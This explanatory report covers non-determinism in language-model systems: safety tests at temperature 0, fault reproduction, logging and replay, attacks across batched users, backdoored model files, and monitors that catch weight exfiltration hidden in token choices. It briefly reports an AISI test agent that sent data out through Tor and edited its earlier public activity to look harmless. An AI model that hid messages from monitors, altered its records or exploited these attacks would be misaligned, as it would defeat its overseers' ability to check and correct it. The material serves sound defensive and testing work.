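A tester may set the temperature to 0 to make a test repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hides risk, because greedy decoding at temperature 0 shows only one answer, roughly the most likely one. If that answer is safe, the test records no risk, whether harmful answers have a combined probability of 0.001% or 30%. Users who sample at a normal temperature may still receive those harmful answers.

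One paper divides prompts into those with a harmful greedy answer, those whose greedy and sampled answers are all safe, and those with a safe greedy answer but at least one harmful sampled answer. It calls the last group concealed risk, which a test at temperature 0 can't find. The paper also claims that concealed risk makes up a larger share of the total in more capable models, but it describes the figures behind that claim as simulations, so the claim still needs real measurements.

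The main argument follows from how greedy decoding works, so it doesn't depend on measurements. It applies when the shop tests at temperature 0 but serves customers at a higher temperature. If the shop also uses temperature 0 in production, customers will rarely see the less likely answers, and the greedy test describes the system fairly well except for near-ties. Greedy tests can also exaggerate a risk. If a refund is slightly more likely than a refusal, the test will fail every time, although the sampled assistant would pay only about half the time. Larsen's models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suspects some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to be useful.

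Joshi and colleagues accept that repeatability is essential in some work, including regression testing, where engineers rerun a fixed set of old cases after every change to see whether it broke anything. Suppose the shop has 1,000 test emails and each has a 1% chance of a different outcome on any run. About ten results will then change after every update, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in a help page. Engineers soon learn to ignore such changes and may ignore a real fault among them. On a repeatable system, the update causes every difference, though a difference might still be harmless, because a small edit to the instructions can change the result when two answers score almost equally.

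A test can sometimes be both sampled and repeatable. A server with batch-invariant kernels can sample at temperature 1 and still give the same answer for the same seed, although Joshi and colleagues exclude sampling from their strictest kind of determinism. A team that runs its own model could test each email with 200 recorded seeds at the temperature it uses in production. This would reveal less likely answers, and an engineer could reproduce any failure from its seed. A customer of a hosted model usually can't do this, and has to choose between many sampled runs at production settings and a greedy test that is only mostly repeatable.

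### Reproducing a fault and confirming a fix

When the shop discovers that an email has triggered an improper refund, an engineer will normally try to reproduce it. At a 3% failure rate, there is a 74% chance that the failure won't recur in ten reruns, and the engineer may close the report as unreproducible. If the refund depended on a near-tie and a busy server, even a thousand reruns on a quiet test machine might not reproduce it.

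A failed fix can look successful for the same reason. Suppose the engineer adds a warning about fraud to the assistant's instructions, runs the email once more and gets a refusal. Without the warning, the assistant would still have refused 97% of the time. The engineer needs 99 runs without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 3%. Even that wouldn't show that the warning had eliminated the failure. If it had cut the rate from 3% to 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 99 runs.

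Comparing counts before and after the change has the same difficulty. Suppose the email triggers 6 refunds in 200 runs before the fix and 1 in 200 after it. If the fix had no effect and the seven refunds fell into the two groups by chance, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time. The engineer also has to test other wordings of the email, since the new warning may block only the one that caused the complaint.

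These numbers apply to fixes that try to change the model's behaviour. Suppose the engineer instead adds ordinary code that rejects any refund above the amount the customer paid. That code gives the same result every time, so a single test can confirm that it rejects the refund from the incident. The test has to supply the exact refund request that the model wrote, so the shop needs to have saved that request.

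### What a log must hold

An investigator who can't make the model repeat a decision has to reconstruct it from records. AISI did this after its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the evaluation within an hour, then used software to search the transcripts of all the runs and had experts read them. Running the agents again couldn't have replaced this work, because the new runs might have gone differently or attacked more people.

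For each run, the shop's log should let an investigator follow the decision from the incoming email to the payment without calling the model again. It needs at least the following:

- The complete text that the model received at each step, including the instructions, search results and tool results exactly as they were. A link to a help page is not enough, because someone may have edited the page since.
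- The complete output of the model at each step, before the orchestrating code parsed or shortened it.
- Every tool call as the code actually sent it, with its arguments, the reply, any errors or retries, and the times at which it started and finished. A transcript alone can show actions in the wrong order, as Khan found with LangGraph.
- The verdict of any guard model, and for any human approval, the name of the approver and the exact request that the person saw.
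- The versions of the code, the instructions and the model, together with the temperature and seed.

Some providers help with the last item. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which customers can use to detect changes to its system. The fingerprint does not record the batch, so two answers with the same fingerprint and seed may still differ.

The orchestrating code should write the log somewhere the agent cannot edit it. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged its proposed code. An agent that could write to its own log might do the same there. The log will also contain customers' personal details and any malicious text the assistant received, so the shop has to restrict who can read it. If investigators use a language model to search the log, an injected instruction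 in it may influence that model too.

Such a log shows what information the model had, what it proposed and what the code did with the proposal, but not why the model chose a refund. If the same model version is still available, the investigator can send it the stored input many times with the payment tool disconnected and count how often it chooses a refund. A rate of 3% suggests that the fraudster was lucky or persistent, and the shop should look for earlier attempts. If the rate is 95%, the email works reliably, and the shop should block it at once and check whether other customers have sent something similar.

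### Record and replay

Record-and-replay tools use the same kind of log to rerun part of the system. During normal operation, a thin layer of code sits between the orchestrating code and everything whose result may vary, including the model, search index, tools, system clock and random number generator. The layer passes on each call and saves the request and reply in order.

In a replay, an engineer starts the orchestrating code with the original email, but the layer returns the saved replies and makes no real calls. The code's call to the model returns Tuesday's answer, and its request to the payment service to send £180 returns Tuesday's confirmation without moving any money. If the layer has captured everything that can vary, the code takes the same path as before, and the engineer can pause at any step to inspect it. When several tools run at once, the layer must also return their replies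 in the order the tools originally finished.

The layer compares each new request with the saved one. If they differ and nobody has changed the code, the recording is missing some input, so replay also helps to find hidden inputs.

Replay can also confirm a fix to the orchestrating code. Suppose the shop now requires a manager's approval for refunds above £100. The engineer replays Tuesday's run with the new code, which receives the model's saved request for £180 and should stop to ask for approval. One replay is enough to confirm this for the recorded run, because nothing in the replay varies. The saved replies no longer fit after the approval request, because the original run never asked a manager, so the engineer has to supply an approval or a rejection by hand.

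A fix to the model's instructions is different because it changes the first request to the model. The saved answer came from the old instructions, so it can't be used to test the new ones. The engineer can still hold the search results and order record constant by reusing the saved copies, and sample new answers from the model with simulated tools. This removes the variation from outside the model, but the engineer still needs about a hundred clean runs to show that the failure rate has fallen below 3%.

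## Shared servers: influence between users, and messages hidden in the variation

The shop can log everything it sends to the model and everything it receives, but not the other requests in the batch, because those belong to other customers of the same provider. One of those customers may be the fraudster. If one customer's request can affect another's answer, an attacker might use this to change the shop's answers or to learn what the shop asked. An intruder who controls the server can also use the variation to hide information in its answers when nobody can say exactly which answer the server should have returned.

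### Noninterference and the free choice

Noninterference, a standard definition of isolation between users in security research, requires that what one user does not change what another can observe. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982. McIver and Morgan's *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* describes it with two users: High, who has secrets, and Low, who must not learn them. High does not interfere if Low would see the same things with or without High's actions.

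Noce (2014) points out in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes* that the original definition was for deterministic machines. On such a machine, a tester can repeat Low's actions exactly, change High's, and see whether Low's view changes. On a non-deterministic machine, Low's view may change for reasons unrelated to High. A tester might instead compare the sets of things Low could see, but a system that leaks can still pass this test.

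Suppose High has a secret bit, and the specification says that a component may show Low either 0 or 1. Low could see either value whatever the secret is, so the specification passes. A programmer then builds a component that shows Low the secret bit. It meets the specification, because its output is always 0 or 1, but it reveals the secret. When an implementation narrows the choices a specification leaves open, computer scientists call it a refinement. They usually expect a refinement to keep the specification's good properties, so they call the loss of secrecy the refinement paradox. McIver and Morgan don't consider it a real paradox, since a refinement may also be slower than another program that meets the same specification.

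Roscoe (1996), in *CSP and determinism in security modelling*, avoided the problem by defining security as determinism from the observer's viewpoint. When High's actions are hidden, Low's actions must determine everything Low sees. The one-bit specification fails because nothing Low does determines whether the output is 0 or 1. Roscoe thought it took a "high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it was allowed to behave insecurely.

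The definition is so strict that it rejects even a component that shows Low a fair coin toss, which reveals nothing about High. *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP* (Roscoe and Huang, 2013) found the definition unworkable in a theory that includes timing, where many processes have no deterministic refinement. McIver and Morgan describe an alternative by Lowe that separates the choices High can control from those it cannot.

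Their own approach measures the leak in bits. If h is the secret and l is what Low sees, the conditional entropy H(h | l) is Low's average remaining uncertainty about h. For one operation of the system,

leak = H(h | l) before − H(h | l) after

The operation's channel capacity is the most it can leak under any starting conditions and any way of making its free choices. The operation is secure if this capacity is zero. With a one-bit secret, a free choice between 0 and 1 has a capacity of one bit, because an implementer may make the choice by copying the secret. A fair coin toss has a capacity of zero, and a program that copies the secret would not count as an implementation of it. But the toss must be independent of the secret. If software derives the toss from a seed, anyone who knows the secret and can choose the seed can still leak the secret.

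### When one request changes another's answer

For a model server, noninterference means that each user's answer depends only on that user's input. Most servers break this rule slightly, because their rounding depends on how many requests they process together in a batch. This influence mainly reveals how busy the server is, and batch-invariant kernels remove it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that adding other requests to a batch generally changed the first request's numerical results, but that the words in those requests never affected them.

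#### Experts with limited capacity

Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because their sub-networks, or experts, accept only a limited number of tokens from one batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

capacity = k · C · (tokens in the batch) / n

Here n is the number of experts, k is the number each token uses, and C is a margin for uneven demand. A common routing method fills each expert's places in batch order. When an expert is full, the system drops later tokens or sends them elsewhere, so one user's tokens can displace another's.

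Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, with the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The model's most probable next token was "2", at 25.9%, followed by "1" at about 20%. They then searched for text to put in the other seven requests of the batch, and found some that made "1" the most probable token without any change to the victim's prompt. If this happened to the shop, its log would show a different answer to the same input, as it would after a harmless rounding difference.

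The conditions of this experiment favored the attacker. Mixtral normally sets no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues added one of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. They also controlled every other request and placed the victim's last. The attack failed when the limit was at least half the batch, or when the victim's request came first. The surest remedy is to remove the limit, which reduces efficiency somewhat. Putting requests in random order also stopped this attack, but does not guarantee protection against others.

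#### Reading another user's prompt

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a related weakness can reveal what another user wrote. In the routing method studied, each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it across the whole batch, up to its limit. If two tokens tie for last place, their order in the batch decides which one gets in. An attacker who correctly guesses the victim's text can create such a tie and detect its effect in the answer to their own request.

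The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words and needed about 100 queries per letter on average. But the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled the positions of both requests in the batch, and could have the victim's request processed with theirs repeatedly. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed to use this routing method, and rounded the routing weights to make ties more likely. The guesses covered only lowercase letters and the space.

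To check a guess, the attacker has to consider every combination of experts that a token might have passed through. The number of combinations is 2^(layers × experts per layer), which is about 65,000 for two layers of eight experts and more than 10²⁴ for ten such layers. The published method is therefore far from working on a full-sized model, although a better method might avoid this search.

#### Models altered before deployment

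*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not need a mixture-of-experts model. It assumes that the attacker can alter the model file before someone deploys it, for example by publishing a converted copy of a popular model. The altered model works normally until a request contains a trigger, and then it mixes data between requests in the same batch. The attacker can then receive another user's answer, replace it, or steer it.

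The first two always work once triggered, because the altered model copies data from one request's place in the batch to another's. Steering is less reliable: when Küchler and colleagues used it to make three small models repeat the victim's question in the answer, it worked in 88% to 100% of cases with the best choice of layer. The attacker cannot normally choose who shares the batch, so the attack is better suited to spying on whoever is there than to reaching one particular shop.

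They also built a program that examines a model file before use. It labels each user's input with a number and follows the labels through every operation, to find out whose data could affect whose output. For each value it stores only the lowest and highest labels. If these are equal, only one user's data can have affected the value.

The program examined 1,680 model files from a public collection. It proved that 361 kept users apart and found leaks in 269, all apparently unintended. The leaks came from dynamic quantisation, which compresses numbers to 8 bits. The affected files set the scale for this compression from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so an extreme value in one request changes the rounding for all the others. Küchler and colleagues think this may be hard to exploit. Still, on some systems, what other users write is a hidden input, as well as the number of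 users. Cankaya found no such effect, possibly because that study tested different software and models.

The remaining 1,050 files got neither result, and each proof covers only one set of input sizes. The program also can't handle operations for which it has no rule, or models whose internal data sizes depend on the input. An organisation that runs its own model can run the program on the input sizes it will serve and get its models from a source it trusts. A customer of a hosted service has to rely on the provider to do this. None of the three studies attacked a commercial service, so they don't show how exposed such services are.

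### Hiding information in acceptable answers

An intruder who controls the server can see the model's weights and every customer's prompts, but still has to get them out unnoticed. The provider has to keep sending answers to customers, so the intruder can hide the data in those answers. If two next words are equally acceptable, the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden information, and a choice among n words can carry up to log₂ n bits. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material is called steganography. It uses the same weakness as the refinement paradox, since a rule that accepts any plausible word lets the server choose one according to a secret.

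*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing most of this freedom by recomputing answers. The provider logs each prompt and answer with the random seed. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and checks whether the model would have chosen the same tokens with that seed.

The trusted server reads the prompt and the recorded answer in a single pass and works out which token should have come next at each position, given the recorded text before it. This is several times faster than generating the answer again. It also keeps a mismatch at one token from spoiling the comparison of later ones, which would happen if the server continued from its own choice.

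#### How far a token is from the expected one

Many servers sample by adding a random offset to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The seed determines the offsets. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure how far the returned token's total falls below that of the expected token:

shortfall = (y* + T · g*) − (y + T · g)

Here y is a token's score, g is its offset, T is the temperature, and the star marks the token that the trusted server expects. If the two tokens match, the shortfall is zero. Rounding can easily produce a small shortfall at a near-tie, but a large one suggests a fault or tampering. In the reported tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

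This comparison can also reveal whether a provider is running the model it advertises. Karvonen and colleagues detected a model compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when answers from the advertised setup came from different types of GPU, because this widened the normal variation. Under those conditions, the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the advertised 1.0 for one model. A customer who uses an open model through a provider can run a version of this test without the provider's help by sending requests at temperature 0 and recomputing the answers on a trusted machine.

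#### A limit on what an intruder can send

Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely rounding alone is to produce each possible token, and count the tokens that would pass the check at each position. The intruder can send nothing at a position where only one token would pass, and at most one bit where two would. Adding these limits across all positions gives an upper limit on how much the intruder can send, however the message is encoded. In their experiments, rounding left more than one possible next token at about 2% of positions.

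For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, this limit was less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send. An intruder who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and below 0.01% in another. The difference greatly affects how many false alarms a provider might have to investigate.

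The limit holds only if the intruder cannot change the log or the trusted server, predict which answers the server will check, or send information another way, such as through message timing. The experiments used ordinary chat prompts, but an intruder working with an outside accomplice could use prompts that leave more tokens open. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that such prompts cut the slowdown from 200 times to about 100 times.

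A large provider also sends so much text that hiding a fraction of a bit in each token may be enough to leak a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token remain available for hidden messages after this kind of check. At 2,000 tokens per second on each of 200,000 GPUs, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the intruder controls all the answers.

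### Telling a hidden message from rounding noise

Honest mismatches are too common for a provider to investigate each one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured them on four open models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the expected ones, but between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one difference. The paper also tested the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that went off at the first token labelled dangerous. The alarm went off for nearly all honest series of 250 answers, and missed every series from an intruder who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how a provider should combine the labels, so this tested one simple way to use them.

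Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead collect evidence over many answers. Their monitor records whether each answer contains a mismatch at a point where the top two totals were at least a set distance apart, since rounding rarely explains those. The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ · (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often A is 1 in honest traffic, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets from earlier answers only. The calculation works like a series of bets that mismatches are more frequent than they should be. On honest traffic the bets don't favour the monitor, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The monitor averages seven such series, one per distance, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. With another 0.5% allowed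 for errors in estimating q, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software stay like those used for the estimate.

The monitor caught every simulated series from an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can confine the message to near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. The monitor detected all such series from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token, but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030. The second model had more honest mismatches at wide distances, so the intruder's mismatches stood out less. More rounding noise therefore makes an intruder harder to detect.

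These rates are too low to steal a large model quickly but high enough to steal small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, sending out a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

#### Removing the noise

A provider could remove the variation that hides messages by making the recomputation exact. Cankaya found that ordinary serving software gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the batch size and the division of work between GPUs were all the same. Some models compressed to integers still gave varying results under these conditions. Their kernels used atomic adds, an operation that Thinking Machines Lab had described as typically absent.

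Most of these conditions stay constant while a server runs. The batch size changes, but the server can record it as one extra number each time it runs the model. The trusted server doesn't need the other users' text, since in these tests only the number of requests mattered. It may not need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia GPU exactly, although most of the tests covered single parts of a small model.

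Once the provider records the batch size, it is no longer a hidden input, and any mismatch indicates a fault or tampering. Cankaya concludes that this removes all plausible deniability, which may be slightly too strong, because a server that can choose its own batch sizes can still somewhat influence near-ties. The provider would also have to check the recorded sizes against the actual traffic, or use batch-invariant kernels.

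## How to find the non-deterministic parts of a system

The batch size is one hidden input, and a provider that knows about it can record it. The shop has other hidden inputs in its search index, customer notes, retry code and courier data, and it has to find them before it can record or limit them. No standard method exists for finding them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that developers still lack a comprehensive framework for managing non-determinism across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside environments.

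A team can do the work with a diagram and a simple rule:

1. Draw every component and every data flow, including retries, fallbacks and anything that writes to memory.
2. List each component's recorded and hidden inputs, and label it fixed, variable or unknown. Treat unknown as variable.
3. Record separately whether an outsider can influence its inputs.
4. Carry the "variable" label forward along the data flows until a fixed check limits what can pass. A fixed check is ordinary code outside the model that accepts or rejects a proposed action by rules set before the run.
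5. List every consequential action that the label reaches.

Drawing components and data flows is normal in threat modelling, which means examining a design for weaknesses before an attacker does. The labels, the separate record of outside influence and the rule for carrying labels forward are a synthesis, not a published method. The rule borrows from taint tracking, in which a program marks untrusted data and follows the mark wherever the data goes. Nobody has measured how many variable parts the procedure would find or miss in a real system.

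### Drawing the system

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) derives a common architecture from open-source agents such as OpenClaw that makes a useful checklist. A gateway receives an event and decides whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime, the agent's orchestrating code, builds the model's input from the session history, stored memories, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It then runs the usual loop of model and tool calls until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a maximum number of steps.

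Some of these details are easy to leave off a diagram. Events include scheduled triggers, so a map that starts only from customers' emails may miss whole runs. The step limit is also a branch, because a run can end there. If the shop's assistant reaches the limit after paying a refund but before noting it, the next run will have no record of the refund.

A skill is a text that describes how to do a task. Pirch and colleagues say that people often mistake it for a fixed sequence of actions. The model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls. On the diagram, a skill is an input to the model, because drawing it as a program would hide this variation.

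The diagram needs an arrow wherever data moves or one component decides whether another runs. The order lookup might return the same record every time, but if the model sometimes skips the lookup, the rest of the run proceeds without that record. A memory needs an arrow into the next run, because that run reads what the assistant stored.

RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* states that most real-world failures begin in the orchestration and "glue code" that connects the parts, though it gives no figures. Architecture diagrams tend to omit this code, but an engineer can find most of it by searching the program for network calls, error handlers, timeouts, caches, random numbers, clock reads and parallel tasks. Each of these can be drawn on the diagram as either a component or an arrow.

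### Labelling each component

The team then lists each component's recorded and hidden inputs. A component is fixed if someone has read its code and configuration and confirmed that it has no hidden inputs. It is variable if a hidden input can change something the next component reads. If nobody can tell, as with another company's service, it is unknown.

When a team doesn't know whether a component is variable or fixed, it is safer to treat it as variable. Wrongly calling it variable may lead the team to build an unnecessary check, while wrongly calling it fixed may leave a payment dependent on something that nobody is monitoring.

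A quicker method is to ask only whether a component contains a language model. Chris and Rich divide the stack this way, calling inference non-deterministic and the harness deterministic because it is "just standard software". *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) applies the method in more detail to a system in which a group of models writes sales messages to a simulated executive. The paper tabulates every component by whether a model is involved. For example, fixed text patterns decide whether the executive accepts a message, and a model only writes the executive's reply.

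A table like that quickly shows where the models are, but it doesn't show everything that can vary. Ordinary software can vary too, as Khan's test of LangGraph showed when fast tool calls overtook slow ones. Nakatsu and Wang's table omits the code that retried failed model calls, which ran in two of their 30 runs. They report that the retries did no harm there, but retrying a payment might cause harm.

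A fixed component can also give varying results because its input varies. The executive's acceptance rule always gives the same verdict on the same message, but the models wrote different messages each time, so one setup won a meeting in 1 run out of 5 and another in 2 out of 5. The rule is still labelled "fixed" because the labels in step 2 describe each component by itself, and step 4 covers the inputs that reach it.

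Calling code "fixed" assumes that nobody changes it. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that can install new skills or modify their own program. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, treats the whole orchestration layer as potentially compromised. Most organizations don't need to be that strict about a small program that the agent cannot edit. But if the agent can write to its own code or settings, those files belong on the diagram as memory, and the code that uses them is variable.

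The list of recorded inputs can also be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports an experiment whose log gave the temperature as 0 for Anthropic's models, although the program had never sent a temperature and the models had run at the provider's default. An input counts as recorded only if the log holds what the program sent, so the engineer should compare the log with a real request.

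### Outside influence, and the four combinations

Whether a component varies and whether an outsider can influence it are separate questions with different remedies. An outsider here is anyone whose text, files or timing can reach the component without the shop's approval, such as a customer, the owner of a web page or a courier. The two answers give four combinations:

| | Outsider can influence the inputs | Outsider cannot |
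|---|---|---|
| **Variable** | An attack works on some runs and fails on others. Resending it gives the attacker another chance, and one passed test proves little. | Accidents. Rare errors appear in normal use, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. |
| **Fixed** | A crafted input works every time or never. The attacker has to search for it, and a test settles the inputs it covers. | An ordinary bug. The same input gives the same wrong result until someone corrects it. |

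The fraudster's refund email belongs in the top left cell. The top right cell could hold a model that reads the shop's own staff rota each month and drafts the wage payments. No customer can reach this model, but it may still draft a wrong payment one month, and rate limits on incoming emails wouldn't prevent that.

The code that reads an order number from an email's subject line belongs in the bottom left. If it picks the wrong number from a subject line that contains two, it will do so every time, so a single test can confirm the repair. Code that totals the day's refunds for the accounts is in the bottom right.

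An outsider's influence spreads along the arrows just as variation does. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents in detail and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. An outsider may therefore have influenced anything the model writes after reading that input, including a search query or a note to itself. The team can label each component with who reaches it directly, then carry this second label forward by the same rule used for variation.

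Outsiders can sometimes influence hidden inputs too, for example by sending a message at a busy hour so that a fallback model handles it. The record in step 3 should therefore cover both recorded and hidden inputs.

### Carrying the label forward

A fixed check rarely removes variation completely. If the shop's code rejects any refund larger than the customer's payment, an £18 order can lose the shop at most £18, but the assistant may still grant the refund one day and refuse it the next. Mandl and colleagues note that their own exit checks may also accept several different results, so another run can produce a different acceptable one. The rule therefore needs three marks: NONE for no variation, LIMITED for variation that has passed a fixed check, and VARIABLE for variation that has not.

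```
order of marks: NONE < LIMITED < VARIABLE

for each component c:
    if label[c] is "fixed":  mark[c] = NONE
    otherwise:               mark[c] = VARIABLE   (variable or unknown)

repeat until no mark changes:
    for each arrow from a to b:
        m = mark[a]
        if m is VARIABLE and a fixed check covers the arrow:
            m = LIMITED
        mark[b] = the higher of mark[b] and m

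for each consequential action x:
    if mark[x] is not NONE:
        list x, its mark and the path that led to it
```

Each action counts as a component for this purpose, with an arrow from whatever triggers it. The loop always ends, even when a memory creates a cycle in the diagram, because marks never go down and each can rise at most twice. A person can do this by hand in a few minutes for a system of ten components.

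Which parts of a system count as non-deterministic depends on what the team accepts as a fixed check. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) gives a usable standard for the boundary between an agent's output and its real effects. The boundary is deterministic if its code makes the same authorisation decision for the same inputs, validates tool parameters repeatably, and turns each approved action into exactly the approved effect. The paper also requires complete, tamper-evident logs, which matter more for an investigation than for deciding whether the boundary is deterministic.

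By this standard, a guard model is not a fixed check, because its verdict may vary. A check in code is not fixed either if the model then rewrites the request, since the new request may differ from the one the code approved.

A check in code has to cover every path to the action, and it limits only the fields it reads. A rule about the amount of a refund leaves the payee and the wording of the email as variable as before. The data that the check compares the request against must not vary either. If the code looks up the customer's payment in a record that the assistant can edit, the assistant can change the limit by editing the record.

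Nakatsu and Wang's deadlock detector is an example of that last problem. They correctly list it as deterministic, but it checks, among other things, whether the models' last message repeated a forbidden link. Whether the detector goes off therefore depends partly on text that changes between runs.

### Measuring one component at a time

The team can test its labels by replaying everything upstream of a component from a saved run, so that the component receives exactly the saved input. It then runs the component live many times and compares the outputs.

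*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a record-and-replay tool that was designed for testing repairs but could also be used to find the non-deterministic parts of a system. Developers mark the agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, then choose which of these run live during a replay while the others return their saved outputs. In one of the six recorded incidents, a refund tool had used an order's ID number as the refund amount.

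Whether the test worked depended on which components ran live. When Chawla and Koul replayed every point from the record, the refund tool's code never ran, so the test still failed after they had repaired that code. The same happened in all six incidents. When they used the saved model output but ran the tool live, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code in all six. The choice also matters when measuring variation, because a component whose output is replayed from the record will look perfectly repeatable.

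Repeating a full replay can also reveal a component missing from the diagram, because any difference between the replays must come from something unmarked. Chawla and Koul got 20 identical replays, but the models in their tests were deterministic stand-ins, so this shows only that the replay mechanism was sound. They also warn that their replay tool cannot reproduce a component that makes hidden reads of a clock or a database, and they recommend using a test copy when running a destructive tool live.

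#### Which outputs to compare

Comparing only the properties that later steps use, as Mandl and colleagues do, leaves out harmless differences such as wording. If the function π keeps just those properties, outputs y and y′ are equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

For the refund tool, π would keep the order number, the amount and the payee. For the customer's inbox, which receives the whole reply, π would keep the full text. One component can therefore be variable towards one neighbour and fixed towards another, so a careful team labels each arrow separately.

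How consistent a system appears depends heavily on which part of its behavior is compared across runs. In one experiment that Khatchadourian recorded, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated 50 invented data problems three times each and decided whether to repair, escalate or quarantine the data. All three runs gave the same decision on 84% of problems, used the same set of tools on 56%, and used the same tools in the same order on 26%.

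In one of these cases, all three runs decided on quarantine, but the first run also called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. A component that reads only the decision would get the same result from all three runs, while the person who receives the escalations would get one only from the first. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, changed its decision between runs on three cases even though it called the same tools in the same order. The stored records did not consistently include the tools' arguments, so nobody could use them to check whether an amount had changed.

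Agreement between runs can also come from the surrounding code rather than the model. When Khatchadourian's program could not find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in the last option on the list ("quarantine" in the data task), so ten unreadable answers would look like ten identical decisions. A model that never called a tool scored 100% for tool-call consistency. Before accepting a perfect score, an engineer should read a few raw outputs.

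Comparing the end of the run instead is misleading, as *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains. The method keeps the earlier steps fixed, redraws one step many times, lets the agent continue to the end each time and counts the bad outcomes. This also redraws every later step, so an early step with no influence on the refund can seem important only because the later step that decides the refund came out differently.

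Shah recommends looking for the latest step at which drawing a new sample still changes the outcome more than chance would explain. This helps an investigator find where a run went wrong. To label a component as deterministic or non-deterministic, the team can stop at that component and compare its output across repeated runs, so that later steps don't affect the result.

Measuring one component at a time can miss failures that happen only when two steps go wrong in the same run. Shah points out that if the tester holds one of the two steps at its bad value, the other seems to cause the failure by itself, and if the tester lets both vary, each can seem irrelevant. After the component tests, the team should also do some runs of the whole chain with the payment tool disconnected.

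#### What repetition misses

Suppose a component gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Khatchadourian calculates that three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43% of the time. Rarer branches take far more runs to detect. If the code takes a branch once in 100 runs on average, 100 runs will miss it 37% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

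Even 300 runs reveal only the hidden inputs that change during the test. If the shop's search index stays the same all afternoon, repeated searches may return the same pages. A fallback rule that takes effect when the main model is overloaded won't run when traffic is light. But an engineer can quickly find that rule in the configuration file and test the fallback by making the call to the main model time out.

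One relevant difference between runs proves that a component is variable, provided the engineer has confirmed that the recorded inputs were the same. Identical runs can't prove that a component is fixed, no matter how many there are, so it should be labeled "fixed" only after someone has read its code and configuration. If the code belongs to another company, the label stays "unknown" however steady the results are.

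Labels also become outdated. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, points out that hosted models drift, so sending the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. The team should date each measured label and repeat the measurement after a model change, an index rebuild or a serving software update.

### The support assistant, component by component

The table applies the procedure to the shop before anyone has added a fixed check on refunds. A team would probably reach these labels by reading the code, but a real shop would have to confirm them.

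| Component | Hidden inputs | Label | Can an outsider influence it? | Path to the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input assembly (orchestrating code) | None | Fixed | Yes, through the email | Input → model → refund |
| Help-page search | State of the index, which copy answers | Variable | Yes, through words in the query | Pages → input → model → refund |
| Order lookup | Edits to the record since the last run | Variable | Yes, through delivery notes | Record → input → model → refund |
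| Courier's tracking service | Not known | Unknown | Yes, the courier controls it | Status → input → model → refund |
| Customer notes (memory) | What earlier runs wrote | Variable | Yes, through earlier emails | Notes → input → model → refund |
| Model alias and fallback rule | Version behind the name, load | Variable | Partly, by choosing a busy time | Chooses the model → refund |
| Model and sampler | Seed, batch size, hardware | Variable | Yes, through everything it reads | Refund request → guard model → payment code → refund |
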